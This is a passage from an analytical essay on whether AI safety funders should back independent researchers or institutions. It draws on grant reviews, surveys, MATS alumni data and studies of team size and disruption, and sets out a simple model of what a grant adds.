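University departments hire and promote researchers largely for their publications and, in many fields, the grants they bring in. A publishable result has to look new to reviewers, suit a journal or conference, and be ready within a few years. Plenty of useful safety research meets these requirements. But a careful demonstration that a popular approach to AI alignment won't work could save a dozen researchers a year of work each and still be hard to publish. The same is true of a long attempt to state a vague problem clearly.

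The pressure to choose safe projects is strongest before tenure, the permanent post that some academics win after a trial period of several years. Suppose an academic with three years left on their contract is choosing between two projects, again with invented figures. One will almost certainly produce two solid papers, worth 1 unit of value to the funder. The other has a 10% chance of a result worth 30 units and otherwise produces nothing. The funder should prefer the risky project, which has an expected value of 3 units. But the academic would be reckless to choose it, because they would have a 90% chance of ending up looking for a job with no papers. Tenure removes that danger for professors, but they still need grants to pay their students, and the students need papers to get jobs.

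A survey of scientists who received Fast Grants suggests that the conditions on grants matter a lot even to established researchers. Fast Grants, an emergency programme for COVID-19 research, raised over $50 million in 2020 and made more than 260 grants. Scientists could apply in under half an hour, and the first awards went out within 48 hours. The programme's founders reported the survey in *what we learned doing fast grants* (2021), an article on the website of a16z, a venture capital firm. Of the recipients who responded, 78% said they would change their research programme "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding without constraints. In that case, 81% expected their research to become more ambitious, 62% said they would work outside their usual field, and 44% said they would pursue more hypotheses that other people thought unlikely. The survey also found that 57% spent over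 a quarter of their time on grant applications.

The figure of almost 80% reflects what grant winners said they would do if their other funders removed the conditions on their money. It does not measure the benefit of paying individuals directly. Applicants had to be principal investigators (scientists who run their own laboratory or research programme) and already working on COVID-19, and many of the winners worked at leading universities. Nobody asked whether they would do better without a university, and an independent researcher with a project grant also has to meet conditions.

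There are also reasons to doubt the size of the figure. The founders didn't report how many people responded. They ran the survey after a year in which many scientists had been waiting to hear whether they could redirect existing grants to pandemic research, which probably made the constraints feel especially frustrating. People are also not very good at saying what they would have done with different funding. In the same survey, 64% of recipients said the work would not have happened without a Fast Grant, yet the founders thought it quite possible that most would have found the money eventually.

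Even if 78% is about right, the survey shows a gap between what scientists do and what they would like to do, while a longtermist funder cares about the gap between what scientists do and what would reduce the risk of catastrophe. A virologist with complete freedom might work on pandemic preparedness or on the evolution of plant viruses. The survey is decent evidence that researchers respond to rewards, but it doesn't show that freedom would bring them closer to any particular funder's goal.

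Universities can also slow work down for reasons unrelated to publication. The founders of Fast Grants paid for trials of existing drugs against COVID-19, but very few went ahead, typically because university ethics boards and similar bodies took so long to approve them. Administrators have an incentive to be cautious because they will be blamed if they approve a trial that goes wrong, while hardly anyone notices a trial that never starts. These delays are a serious problem in medicine but probably a much smaller one in AI safety, where a lot of research needs only a computer.

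### Funding people rather than projects

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists funded in two different ways. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American charity, funds selected biomedical scientists for years at a time, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research funder, mostly pays for defined projects, reviews them more often and is less forgiving at renewal.

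The comparison group was NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and so had similar records. Azoulay and his co-authors looked at how each group's output changed after the HHMI appointments. The HHMI scientists published roughly 40% more papers than expected from the comparison group's output, and almost twice as many among the most-cited 1%. They also failed more often, being about a third more likely to publish a paper that did worse than their least-cited earlier one. Their topics changed in ways that suggest they were exploring new ideas.

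A funder of risky research would want this pattern, but it isn't evidence for funding independent researchers. HHMI's scientists stayed in the universities and institutes where they already worked, with their students and colleagues around them, and only the terms of their funding changed. Some of the caution that people blame on universities therefore comes from grants, and a funder can remove it by changing the grant terms, without researchers having to leave their institutions.

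The study can't isolate the effect of tolerating failure, because HHMI support also brought prestige and a generous budget. HHMI may also have recognised promise that the matched scientists lacked, a problem that also affects comparisons between university departments. Still, I expect at least part of the difference to come from the funding terms, since taking more risks should lead to both more breakthroughs and more flops.

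A typical grant to an independent researcher looks more like the NIH arrangement. The LTFF's average grant paid for around five months of work, at its estimate of about $100,000 per person-year. The fund was also stricter about renewals than about first grants. A funder persuaded by Azoulay and colleagues has at least as much reason to change its grant terms as to favour independent researchers.

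Longer grants alone may not be enough to make researchers take more risks. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered academics hypothetical grants with randomly varied features and asked how each would affect their research strategy. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but not other academics. Myers and Tham infer that long grants and job security work best together. Independent researchers lack job security, so longer grants might not make them much more willing to take risks. However, junior academics may be cautious because they have to impress a tenure committee, which independent researchers do not. The survey can't settle this because it covered only academics and recorded intentions rather than behaviour.

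### Small teams and new ideas

Some people prefer independent research because they think that large groups refine existing ideas while small ones find new ones. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, tested this on more than 40 million papers, along with patents and software. They used a measure of disruption that depends on how later researchers cite a paper. If they cite it without the work it built on, it seems to have replaced that work. If they cite both together, it seems to have developed it. The formula is

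D = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

where F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite its references but not the paper. D runs from −1 to 1, and higher values mean more disruption.

Disruption fell steadily as teams grew. A solo author was as likely as a team of five to write one of the most-cited 5% of papers, but 72% more likely to write one of the most disruptive 5%. Part of this difference arises because people in small teams study different things, but nearly two thirds of it remained when the researchers compared papers by the same scientist and controlled for their content. A later version, covering more than 65 million papers, patents and software products, appeared in *Nature* in 2019 as *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*.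 Evans told UChicago News, in *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, that funders should act more like venture capitalists and back many smaller, largely disconnected efforts.

Other researchers have disputed the measure since. Alexander Petersen and colleagues controlled for the number of references and citations and found that larger teams were slightly more disruptive. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that Petersen's group had counted citations for only five years after publication. They reproduced the result, then showed that small teams were again more disruptive when citations were counted for ten years or more. On their account, small teams' best work takes a decade or longer to be recognised. Even if they are right, a funder who expects the most important decisions about AI within a few years can't wait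 that long.

The preprint *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) traced the problem to the length of reference lists. Suppose, as an invented example, that a paper has five references, and that 12 later papers cite it but none of its references, 8 cite both, and 20 cite only its references. D is then (12 − 8) ÷ 40, or 0.1. If the same paper had 30 references, later papers would be more likely to share one of them. The counts might become 6, 14 and 180, and D would fall to (6 − 14) ÷ 200, or −0.04, although the idea in the paper is the same. Larger teams cite more references, which lowers their scores.

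Huang and Xie corrected for this in two ways. First, they randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of solo authors. Larger teams were then more disruptive, whether citations were counted over two years, thirty years or without limit. Second, they devised a new measure that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the scores. Solo papers had the lowest average, 0.19, and papers with ten or more authors had the highest, 0.25. The new measure was much better than the old one at distinguishing papers on six lists of recognised breakthroughs, including Nobel Prize work, from ordinary papers.

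Neither correction is conclusive. Deleting references makes any paper look more disruptive, because later papers that cite it with a deleted reference now seem to cite it alone. Only the larger teams' papers lost references, so this method may overcorrect. The new measure favours highly cited papers. Suppose a paper has 1,000 citations, one of its references also has 1,000, and 50 later papers cite both. The paper scores 900 ÷ 1,950, or about 0.46, against that reference. A paper with 40 citations, 2 of them shared with the same reference, scores 36 ÷ 1,038, or about 0.03, although each paper shares 5% of its citations with the reference. Prize-winning papers have very many citations and larger teams' papers have somewhat more than average, so both results may partly reflect popularity. Huang and Xie warn against treating the link with team size as causal.

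It seems safest to treat the claim that small teams are more disruptive as unproven, and a funder shouldn't rely on it much. The claim is especially doubtful for technical AI safety. Engineering and computing were the consistent exceptions in the original study, and its data excluded conference papers, where those fields publish much of their work.

These studies measure the number of authors on a paper, not whether they work independently. A professor with a university's support may write alone, while an independent researcher may have four co-authors. Wu and colleagues also found that, among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged funding from major government agencies, those by small teams were no more disruptive than those by large ones. Perhaps reviewers chose safer proposals, applicants wrote proposals to suit the reviewers, or teams felt bound to do what they had promised. Any of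 these could also happen when an independent researcher receives a grant.

### Incentives inside AI companies

A charitable funder has little reason to pay the salary of someone at a wealthy AI company, so company incentives matter to it mainly when an applicant would otherwise take a company job. The funder then has to judge how much good that job would do.

*The case for independent AI safety funding*, which a funder published soon after leading AI companies announced a joint $10 million safety fund, points out that companies have reasons to speed up AI development for their investors, to prefer safety measures that help them financially, and to play down risks in products they are trying to sell. It adds that companies choose safety research that suits their strengths, such as testing large models for dangerous abilities, and neglect areas such as alignment theory. The piece was an appeal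 for donations and offers reasons rather than measurements, and its list of neglected topics is now some years old.

Commercial pressure can affect which topics a team studies, what it publishes and what its members are willing to conclude. If a safety researcher finds a weakness in a model on sale, outsiders would like to know about it, but the company may delay publication to prevent criminals from exploiting it or to protect its own business. Outsiders can't easily tell which motive prevailed. Staff who own shares in the company have a further reason to hope that the weakness is minor. Product work can also crowd out research without anyone behaving badly. When a launch is a month away, the company may ask the safety team to help and postpone research on problems that matter only for much more capable models.

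AI companies reply that some safety research is best done where the models are built. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that leading developers are uniquely placed to do work that requires the newest models and a lot of computing power. It also says that releasing models gradually reveals problems early and shows which safeguards work in practice. A researcher inside a company can find a problem and help fix it in a product that millions of people use, and a modest improvement to that product may do more good than a better idea that no developer adopts.

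That advantage is substantial but not exclusive. According to *The case for independent AI safety funding*, companies have adopted some methods that smaller non-profits and academics explored first. OpenAI also concedes that big developers have no comparative advantage in many kinds of useful research, and it names conceptual and theoretical work as something outsiders should do. The company has an interest in looking generous, so the concession isn't purely candid, but it matches the obvious division of labour. Criticism of the company should also come from outsiders.

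Both documents use "independent" to mean outside the big AI companies. The appeal was for money for researchers at non-profits and in academia. OpenAI announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, a fund created by the British government's AI Security Institute. The fund typically gives projects between £50,000 and £1 million. The worry about conflicts of interest is therefore a reason to fund people who don't work for AI companies, and a university or non-profit post addresses it as well as a grant to someone working alone.

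### Non-profits with a mission

The incentive argument is much weaker against a non-profit that exists to reduce catastrophic risk. Such an institute has no students to teach and no product to sell, and its managers can reward a useful memo that no journal would print. If its goal is close to the funder's, independence loses most of its supposed advantage, and the institute still provides colleagues and supervision. Gleave's opponents complained about academic and industry labs, so they could consistently have agreed with him about an institute like this.

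Non-profits also have incentives that can distort research. They need donors, so they have reasons to pick projects that will look good in an annual report. They may also keep a programme going after it has stopped being useful, because people's jobs depend on it. A founder's favourite theory can become the organisation's view. One advantage is that the person judging the work is usually a manager who has seen the drafts. A funder will learn more about a non-profit from what its last few promotions or contract renewals rewarded than from its mission statement.

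### What independent researchers are rewarded for

The argument for independence also assumes that incentives are better outside institutions, which is its least examined assumption. Independent researchers have no tenure committee or product manager to satisfy, but they still depend on funders for next year's income.

Independent researchers in AI safety often have to please one of a small number of funders, and at the LTFF one enthusiastic manager could be enough to secure a grant. Although these funders share the longtermist goal, they reward what they believe is valuable, so the incentive is only as good as their judgement. A researcher who suspects that a funder's favourite approach is hopeless has to choose between saying so and protecting their chances of renewal. They may also want a job at an AI company later, which would give them much the same reason as its employees to be tactful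 about the company.

Votes on public forums are another reward. On the Effective Altruism Forum, they can matter to someone with few other signs of success to show a funder, though Sempere found that they don't always go to the better work. Readers can respond immediately to a clear, surprising post on a subject they are already discussing. They are less able to judge a long technical argument, and few will vote for a post reporting that an approach failed. Journals have the same biases, but their reviewers have at least agreed to read the whole paper.

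Short grants favour safe projects for the same reason that short academic contracts do, and their deadlines are usually closer. Myers and Tham found that longer and larger grants made academics less concerned with speed, and concluded that much of the racing in science is competition for resources. Researchers who leave a university still face that competition unless their new funding gives them more time than their old funding did.

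Money from AI companies can also reach independent researchers. OpenAI's $7.5 million is about a fifth of the Alignment Project's budget, and much of the new philanthropy that Lundin expects will come from people who became rich from AI. OpenAI says its money does not influence which grants the project makes, and there is no evidence that it does. But a grantee who knows where the money comes from might still hesitate to publish criticism of the donor.

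Researchers can ignore many of these pressures if they have savings, a reputation that would attract several funders, or a tenured post doing theoretical work that needs no laboratory. A first-time grantee with six months of funding and no other offers can ignore very few, and may be less free to follow their own judgement than a junior researcher at an institute that doesn't expect quick results.

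## What the record of past grants shows

The independent researchers whom the LTFF supported should have done well compared with the organisations it supported if working alone mostly frees researchers from bad incentives, and badly if it mostly deprives them of supervision and colleagues. The fund's early grants have been old enough to judge for years, but hardly anyone has tried.

### Sempere's review

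The best-known review of past grants is Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, from 2021, which looked at what became of the grants from November 2018 and April 2019. Sempere searched briefly for each grantee on Google, the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post their work. He then judged whether the grantee had done what the fund's managers had hoped for or, if the plan had changed, something similarly valuable. He wanted 80% of the value of a full evaluation for 20% of the time, so he consulted few other people.

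| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

He left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because he saw a possible conflict of interest.

The success rate depends heavily on how one counts the six grants about which Sempere found very little. Eleven grants met or beat expectations, which is 48% of all 23 but 65% of the 17 he could judge. The lower figure counts all six as failures. Sempere initially did the same, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he learned that a few people had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. The higher figure assumes that the six did as well as the rest, which seems generous. If all six had succeeded,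 the rate would be 74%. These six grants were also larger, averaging about $48,000 against $30,000 for the others, so some of the fund's largest grants were among those with the least public information.

Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40%, which is closer to the share of money that went to successful grants (41%) than to the share of grants that succeeded. He found the rate disappointing but thought it might reflect the right amount of risk. One reader instead thought that so many successes meant the fund was taking too little risk. Another pointed out that the figures were consistent with a single grant having produced 99% of the good. A count of successes can't rule that out, because it weights modest and enormous successes equally.

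### How a remark about individuals became a claim about researchers

When a reader asked whether organisations or individuals had done better, Sempere replied that individuals had, but that there weren't many organisations. He said most individuals with a research project had visibly done well, and those who had not done well seemed to have had vaguer plans. He cautioned that he had seen only the fund's public explanations, not the applications, and that he might have been calling plans vague because they had failed.

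In a later argument with the LTFF's managers, a Forum commenter cited the review as finding that independent researchers outperformed organisations. The commenter mentioned the small sample but changed the review's "individuals" to "independent researchers". The commenter concluded that the data didn't justify the managers' hesitation about independent research, and argued that applicants know their own psychology and options much better than a busy grantmaker does.

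One manager disputed that the fund was sceptical of independent research, since hardly any other funder had supported as many independent researchers. But the manager thought independent research was "a pretty big trap" for certain people and could waste a lot of talent, so each grant needed care. The manager was even more hesitant to recommend graduate school. Someone else at EA Funds believed the LTFF's highest-rated grant ever had been for independent research, and said the fund mainly wanted to avoid paying people to work alone when they might do much better in an organisation.

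Neither reply disputes the commenter's reading of the review. The commenter and the managers could both be right, because the commenter was comparing group averages while the managers were worried about particular people. But the commenter's reading is much stronger than the review can support, for several reasons.

Sempere never published the breakdown between individuals and organisations, so nobody else can check how many organisations there were. He kept his notes on individual grantees private, apart from two examples, because a bad public review could hurt somebody who had taken a sensible risk and because some of his judgements were speculative. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the 17 grants he could judge included 13 to individuals, of which 9 succeeded, and 4 to organisations, of which 2 succeeded. Individuals would have the higher success rate, at 69% to 50%. If one more organisation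 had succeeded, organisations would lead by 75% to 69%.

Sempere also judged each grant against its own aim, and the aims differed greatly. *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 Grant Decisions* describes a grant to Ought, an AI alignment non-profit. The grant was partly meant to make Ought less dependent on its two main funders, and simply receiving the money achieved that to some extent. The fund's managers had kept an earlier grant small because they thought Ought needed staff more than money. A researcher with a $20,000 grant and no other income could fail at a much harder task and still contribute more.

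The individuals weren't all independent researchers either, and some weren't researchers at all. One of the two examples Sempere published was a $50,000 grant to Vyacheslav Matyuhin for a community centre in Moscow. Other recipients listed under their own names in April 2019 included the organiser of a summit on biological risks, someone expanding a forecasting platform and a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard. Their success would be weak evidence on whether research goes better without an employer.

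In the review, grantees with experience in the kind of work they proposed did significantly better than those without it. Someone who had read the private version agreed, and distinguished having produced something valuable before from merely having prestige. With so few grants, this is only suggestive, but it gives funders a reason to pay more attention to what applicants have already done than to whether they have an employer.

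### The criticism of 2024

*Review of Past Grants* (Nicolae, 2024) was much less sympathetic. Nicolae searched EA Funds' grants database and could find no trace of a video game for which the LTFF had paid a company $100,000 in July 2022. The game was supposed to explain the stop-button problem, the difficulty of building an AI system that won't resist being switched off. Nicolae claimed to have found numerous other cases, many of them worse, including independent researchers whose proposals had not yet led to any published papers.

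That would be troubling if it were common, but Nicolae gave no count of these researchers and no comparison with grants to organisations. Ten unproductive grants would be a much worse result out of 20 than out of 300. A lack of papers is also a weak sign of failure in a field where people publish much of their work on forums, and some of Sempere's grantees who seemed to have produced nothing had in fact produced something. The one case Nicolae described in detail was a grant to a company, not to an independent researcher.

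The fund's managers conceded part of the criticism in the discussion under *Review of Past Grants*. The main evaluator of the grant for the game called it a bad grant in retrospect and probably wouldn't make it again. But the evaluator argued that most early-stage projects of this kind come to nothing, and that $100,000 would pay a competent software engineer for only two to five months at market rates. The grant was also made when funding was at its most abundant, with much of it coming from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Good projects were hard to find then, and the bar for funding was lower.

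Changes in the funding bar complicate any use of the record. A funder can infer little from a project that cleared a low bar and then failed about how projects would do under a higher one. If the fund gave an unusually large share of its money to individuals while the bar was low, individuals as a group would look worse for reasons unrelated to working alone.

Some of the missing evidence exists but is unpublished. Grantees sent in progress reports every six months, and one of the fund's staff offered to check Nicolae's cases against them. The fund had also commissioned some retrospective evaluation but was unhappy with the results. Another participant, who had examined EA Funds in 2022, said it had received roughly $50 million and never published an assessment of completed grants. They argued that, as a result, nobody really knew whether grants to individuals were more effective than grants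 to established organisations. After hearing about Sempere's review, they thought that two dozen grants from a single fund did little to change that conclusion.

One participant thought it reasonable to spend 2% to 8% of the fund's budget on evaluation, but doubted that donors would like paying for it. Even 2% of the LTFF's lifetime total of just under $35 million would have been about $700,000, or seven person-years at the fund's own estimate of its costs. That seems a fair price for evidence that could have guided the rest of the spending, although much of the money would have gone on evaluating grants too small to influence any later decision.

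### Where trainees go afterwards

Alumni of a training programme are more comparable than recipients of assorted grants because they started at a similar stage. In 2024, MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, surveyed alumni of its first four rounds, which ended in summer 2023. It received 72 responses, a response rate of 46%. Of these respondents, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. Since starting the programme, 68% had published alignment research, most often as a LessWrong post.

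The programme's report doesn't give separate publication rates for independent and employed researchers, which are the figures a funder would most like to see. Comparing them would be unreliable, though, because with roughly 21 independent researchers and 35 employed ones, a gap of up to about 25 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

More than half of the alumni also didn't answer, and people who have left a field are probably less likely to fill in a survey about their career in it. The response rate implies about 157 alumni, of whom about 56 reported doing alignment work of either kind. The true share could be as low as 36% if everyone who didn't answer had left, though that is surely too pessimistic. In a 2026 notice to applicants, MATS put the share of its pre-2025 graduates working directly in AI safety or security at 80%.

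A smaller follow-up gives a better idea of why people work independently. In 2024, 36 researchers stayed on for a four-month extension of MATS, which generally required a grant from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy. About five months after it ended, MATS heard from 18 of them. Six were doing independent research, four were studying for a doctorate, and three had no work. In an earlier survey, near the end of the extension, almost all respondents had named an existing safety organisation as their first or second choice. Several people later said they were working independently while they looked for a permanent post.

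So a large share of these independent researchers hadn't chosen independence over a job. Any comparison with employed alumni is therefore biased against independent work, because employers have already picked the candidates they thought strongest. The pattern also fits the bridge grant better than the long-term independent career that Gleave was reluctant to fund.

The 2025 survey is larger but no more helpful on this question. MATS had 123 respondents, and warned that engaged and successful people were more likely to take part. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* puts the number of alumni at about 446, which would make the response rate about 28%, though the two counts may not refer to the same date. The results have no separate category for independent researchers, and the employer categories overlap, which makes them hard to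 use. For example, in the most recent cohort, 94% of respondents count as working at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a leading AI company.

In the most recent cohort, 33% had published something since the programme, compared with 70% to 100% in the three oldest cohorts in the results. These groups are small, with between 4 and 18 people each, but the most likely explanation is that research takes time. A comparison of independent and employed researchers would have to allow the same number of years for both, because people who had just left training would otherwise lower the publication rate of whichever group had more of them.

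### What larger funders have reviewed

Coefficient Giving has far more money and many more grantees than the LTFF ever had, but the reviews it did under its old name, Open Philanthropy, concern other questions. In autumn 2020 Open Philanthropy ran an invitation-only survey of about 200 people on what had helped them get into longtermist work. Its longtermist community-building team later became more confident in its past grants because grantees were bringing in promising people at a good rate, and Open Philanthropy reported that the team was spending less time evaluating opportunities as a result. That judgement was about recruitment, and it is little evidence of how productive the recruits were once they had started.

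Open Philanthropy also checked its predictions about how its grants would turn out. According to a summary in *Open Philanthropy*, a wiki page on the blog Astral Codex Ten's coverage of the funder, its probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that things it thought 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. Its accuracy was better than chance but not very impressive. If a large professional funder can do no better than that, a fund manager's prediction that a particular applicant will or won't do well working independently deserves some caution.

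Manifund has gone further in publishing results. It gives budgets to people who know the field and lets them choose which projects to support, a practice called regranting. In a 2026 appeal for donations, Manifund described a handful of successes among its grants since 2023, some chosen with the help of an AI model's ranking. The grants behind these successes total about $741,000, or 14% of the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on regranting. The other 86% is listed on a public dashboard, but nobody seems to have sorted it into successes and failures, or into individuals and organisations.

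Manifund argued that a few successes can justify a whole programme, which is reasonable if one of them is large enough. Its best example is Timaeus, a research organisation that received $143,000 of its first funding in August 2023. Timaeus later merged with another organisation, Resolution, which then won a $160 million grant. Manifund treated the original grant like an investor's stake and calculated that it had grown 53-fold, to $7.6 million, which is more than the whole regranting budget to date.

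This measure doesn't help a funder choose between people and institutions. It scores a project by how much money later funders put into it, and only an organisation can absorb $160 million. A researcher who stayed independent and solved an important problem for $80,000 a year would score very low. Manifund's list of successes includes no researcher who stayed independent, but that would be likely under this measure even if such researchers had done excellent work.

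### Four careers

Robert Miles, the video-maker, is the best-documented case of someone who stayed independent for years on LTFF money. Sempere reported that the nine videos Miles made in the two years after his first grant averaged 107,000 views, up from about 20,000 before the grant. Assuming one grant a year, each view cost the fund around 7 cents. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, though he could not tell whether the videos were producing researchers or donors. In the 2024 discussion of LTFF grants, one participant knew of people who said these videos led them to work on AI safety. But Miles gets a response from his audience to every video, while a theorist working alone may wait a year to learn that an idea was no good.

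In July 2023, Manifund's regrantors gave Joseph Bloom, who had been an independent researcher for six months, $25,000 to continue for another six. He used the time to release SAE Lens, a software library for studying the internals of AI models, and to work with Google DeepMind on a related project. He now leads work on model transparency at the British government's AI Security Institute.

Rob Long, an expert on whether AI systems could be conscious, received an even smaller grant of $7,200 in October 2023 to spend five weeks on research instead of applying for jobs. He founded Eleos AI about a year after receiving the grant, which he called "absolutely clutch" in his final report. Eleos AI has raised more than $2 million and has tested a leading AI model for signs relevant to its welfare.

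The closest thing to an account of stopping comes from an anonymous respondent to MATS's 2024 survey, who had spent years applying for AI safety jobs that fitted their constraints. They had tried living on short-term grants but found it too stressful, and had begun to doubt that they would have much impact, though they did not say they had left the field. Another respondent, who was grateful for the contacts they had made in the programme, called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome".

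Bloom and Long both did well alone for a short time and then moved into an organisation, so their careers support Gleave's preference for bridge grants more than they support long-term independence. But these cases are a very biased sample. Manifund picked its two from several years of grants for a fundraising appeal. The LTFF similarly featured a few grants "with outstanding outcomes" on its website, according to a copy kept by Granted AI, a directory of funding opportunities. People who stop have little reason to write about it, and funders have good reasons not to name them, so we can't tell from Bloom and Long whether one such grant in three works out or one in fifty.

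### The comparison that would answer the question

A proper test would blindly compare people who narrowly won a research post with people who narrowly missed one, as suggested earlier. Those who missed out would need grants to work alone, similar in size and length to the funding for the post, because otherwise the test would compare having an income with having none. The study would also have to cover unpublished work and people who left the field.

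The number of people required depends on how big a difference the funder wants to detect. If a share p₁ of one group and p₂ of the other produce something the judges consider useful, the number needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and, if there is none, a 5% chance of a false positive. With invented success rates of 50% for employed researchers and 30% for independent ones, the study would need about 90 people in each group. With rates of 50% and 40%, it would need about 385 in each group, or 770 altogether. The LTFF made only slightly more than 770 grants in its whole existence, and many of them were unrelated to research.

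These numbers apply to counting successes. Comparing the average value of the work is much harder when a few results are worth far more than the rest. Suppose the standard deviation in value between researchers is three times the average, and the average is 25% higher in one setting than in the other. The study would then need more than 2,200 people in each group, which is too many for a field of this size.

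The smaller version looks feasible. According to MATS, about 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 round, some 600 reached the last stage and around 120 received offers. A funder could offer 90 of the strongest finalists who missed out six months of pay to work alone, and compare them with those who got in. At the LTFF's estimate of about $100,000 per person-year, the grants would cost about $4.5 million. This would test a supervised training programme rather than a permanent job, but it would cover the early-career applicants for whom supervision probably matters most.

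## Finding out whether the applicant could join an organisation

Nobody has run that trial, so a funder has to work out what each applicant would do without a grant. The funder has to do this before setting the bar for funding, because an applicant's likely output at an institute is a reason not to fund them only if an institute would take them. If someone would produce twice as much in an organisation but no organisation will hire them, the field loses nothing when they work alone.

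### Putting a value on the grant

In the earlier example, the funder knew whether Fay had a job to go to, but funders usually have to estimate the chance. Let I be what the applicant would produce independently during the grant, and E what they would produce at an organisation over the same period. Let q be the chance that they would take a job there if they didn't get the grant, and R the output of whoever would fill the job if they didn't take it.

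With the grant, the field gets I. It also gets R if the grant draws the applicant away from a job, which has probability q. Without the grant, the field gets E with probability q. Otherwise it gets nothing, on the assumption that an applicant with neither a grant nor a job produces nothing. The grant therefore adds

I + qR − qE = I − q(E − R)

Suppose, using invented figures, that I is 0.6, E is 1 and q is 0.5. If the runner-up for the job would produce 0.9, R is 0.9 and the grant adds 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. If the job would stay empty, R is 0 and the grant adds only 0.1. The applicant and the proposal are the same in both cases, but the grant is worth more than five times as much when there is a good runner-up.

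If no organisation would take the applicant, q is 0 and the grant adds the full 0.6, however well they might have done in a job. If the job would stay empty without the applicant, the grant does harm when q is above 60%. If a runner-up who produces 0.9 would fill it instead, the grant does good even if the applicant was certain to take the job.

In practice q and R both depend on whether the field is short of jobs or short of people. When 200 capable people compete for five posts, each has a small chance and the runner-up is nearly as good as the winner, so the field loses little if one of them takes a grant instead. When organisations can't fill their posts, a capable applicant would probably get one, and nobody adequate would fill it if they took the grant, so the field loses much more.

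The assumption that applicants would otherwise produce nothing is often false. Some would continue their research in the evenings, and the funder should subtract the value of that work. Marius Hobbhahn (2023), in *There should be more AI safety orgs*, worried that people who couldn't find safety jobs would join technology company teams that make AI more capable. If an applicant would do this without a grant, funding them is worth more than the formula suggests.

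R should count only what the runner-up would add by moving, since they may leave useful work behind. If the post stays empty, the organisation can spend the salary on something else, so 0.1 is probably a little too low.

### Checking what keeps an applicant out

Location is one of the easier constraints to check. A reader of Hobbhahn's essay pointed out that many people live in an area, or even a country, with no AI safety organisation, and can't or don't want to move. A funder can ask whether a partner's job, children, a sick parent or a visa ties the applicant to one place, and which remote employers they have tried. The funder can also ask likely employers whether they sponsor visas. If the cost of moving is the only obstacle, paying for the move is much cheaper than funding a year of independent work.

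Family ties also affect who applies for grants. Hobbhahn thought that almost nobody with a family or an established career would take the risk of independent research. A funder who mostly supports individuals will get few applications from such people, and might wrongly conclude that few of them want to work on AI safety.

To find out whether there are enough openings, a funder can ask which jobs the applicant has applied for in the past year, how far they got, and when they will hear about the rest. With the applicant's permission, the funder can also ask a hiring manager how close the decision was and how good the next candidate is. Funders rarely ask about the next candidate, but the answer gives an estimate of R. A suitable post that has been vacant for six months suggests that R is close to zero.

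An organisation may also like an applicant but have nobody to supervise them. The funder can test this by asking whether the organisation would take the person if somebody else paid the salary. If it would, the obstacle is money, and the funder could pay for the post instead of making an independent grant. If it wouldn't, more money won't create a place this year.

Even a shortage of supervision may be less widespread than it looks. Ryan Kidd of MATS reported, in the comments on his essay *AI safety undervalues founders*, that MATS accepted every would-be mentor in summer 2022 but only 27% for its winter 2026 programme. Some of those it turned away may not be good supervisors, but others might have an hour a week for a grantee without one.

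Applicants sometimes say that no organisation works on their topic. One of Kidd's readers noted that Goodfire already does standard research on the internals of AI models and METR already tests what models can do. An applicant who proposes something similar should be able to explain why they don't want to work there. If the topic is new, the funder should ask a specialist whether others have missed it or have good reasons to avoid it. The funder should also ask whether the applicant would change topic to get a job. If so, E is the value of the work the employer would give them, which may be much lower than the value of their own project done with good colleagues.

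A poor fit with employment is the hardest constraint to verify. Some people do bad work under a manager or on a fixed timetable, and some have health problems that rule out a normal job. Applicants are the best judges of this, but they have a reason to describe a preference as a necessity. The funder can often learn more by talking to a former supervisor, or by asking the applicant what went wrong in their last job and whether a part-time or remote post would have the same problem. The funder doesn't need medical details.

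None of this will give a precise value for q, but it should be enough to tell 10% from 60%. With the invented figures above, if the post would stay empty without the applicant, a grant adds 0.5 when q is 10% and nothing when q is 60%.

### What a rejection shows

Competition for places is intense. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. Operations jobs are competitive too, and Kidd puts the hiring rate for them at MATS at about 2%. One person trying to enter the field told Hobbhahn that colleagues had been among more than 500 applicants for a single post.

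A rejection in these conditions is only weak evidence about ability, as Bergal and Gleave agreed in 2020. Suppose 100 people apply, 30 of them would do good work, and the employer can identify those 30 perfectly. If it has 5 places, 25 of the 95 people it rejects would have done good work, so the funder's estimate of the chance that a rejected applicant would do good work should fall only from 30% to 26%. If it has 25 places, only 5 of the 75 would have, and the estimate should fall to 7%.

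Real employers also make mistakes, which weakens the evidence further. Ten rejections count for less than ten separate pieces of evidence, because the same gap in the applicant's CV may have put off every employer. The stage of rejection matters too, since someone rejected in the last round has already passed several tests, and a funder may reasonably think better of them than before.

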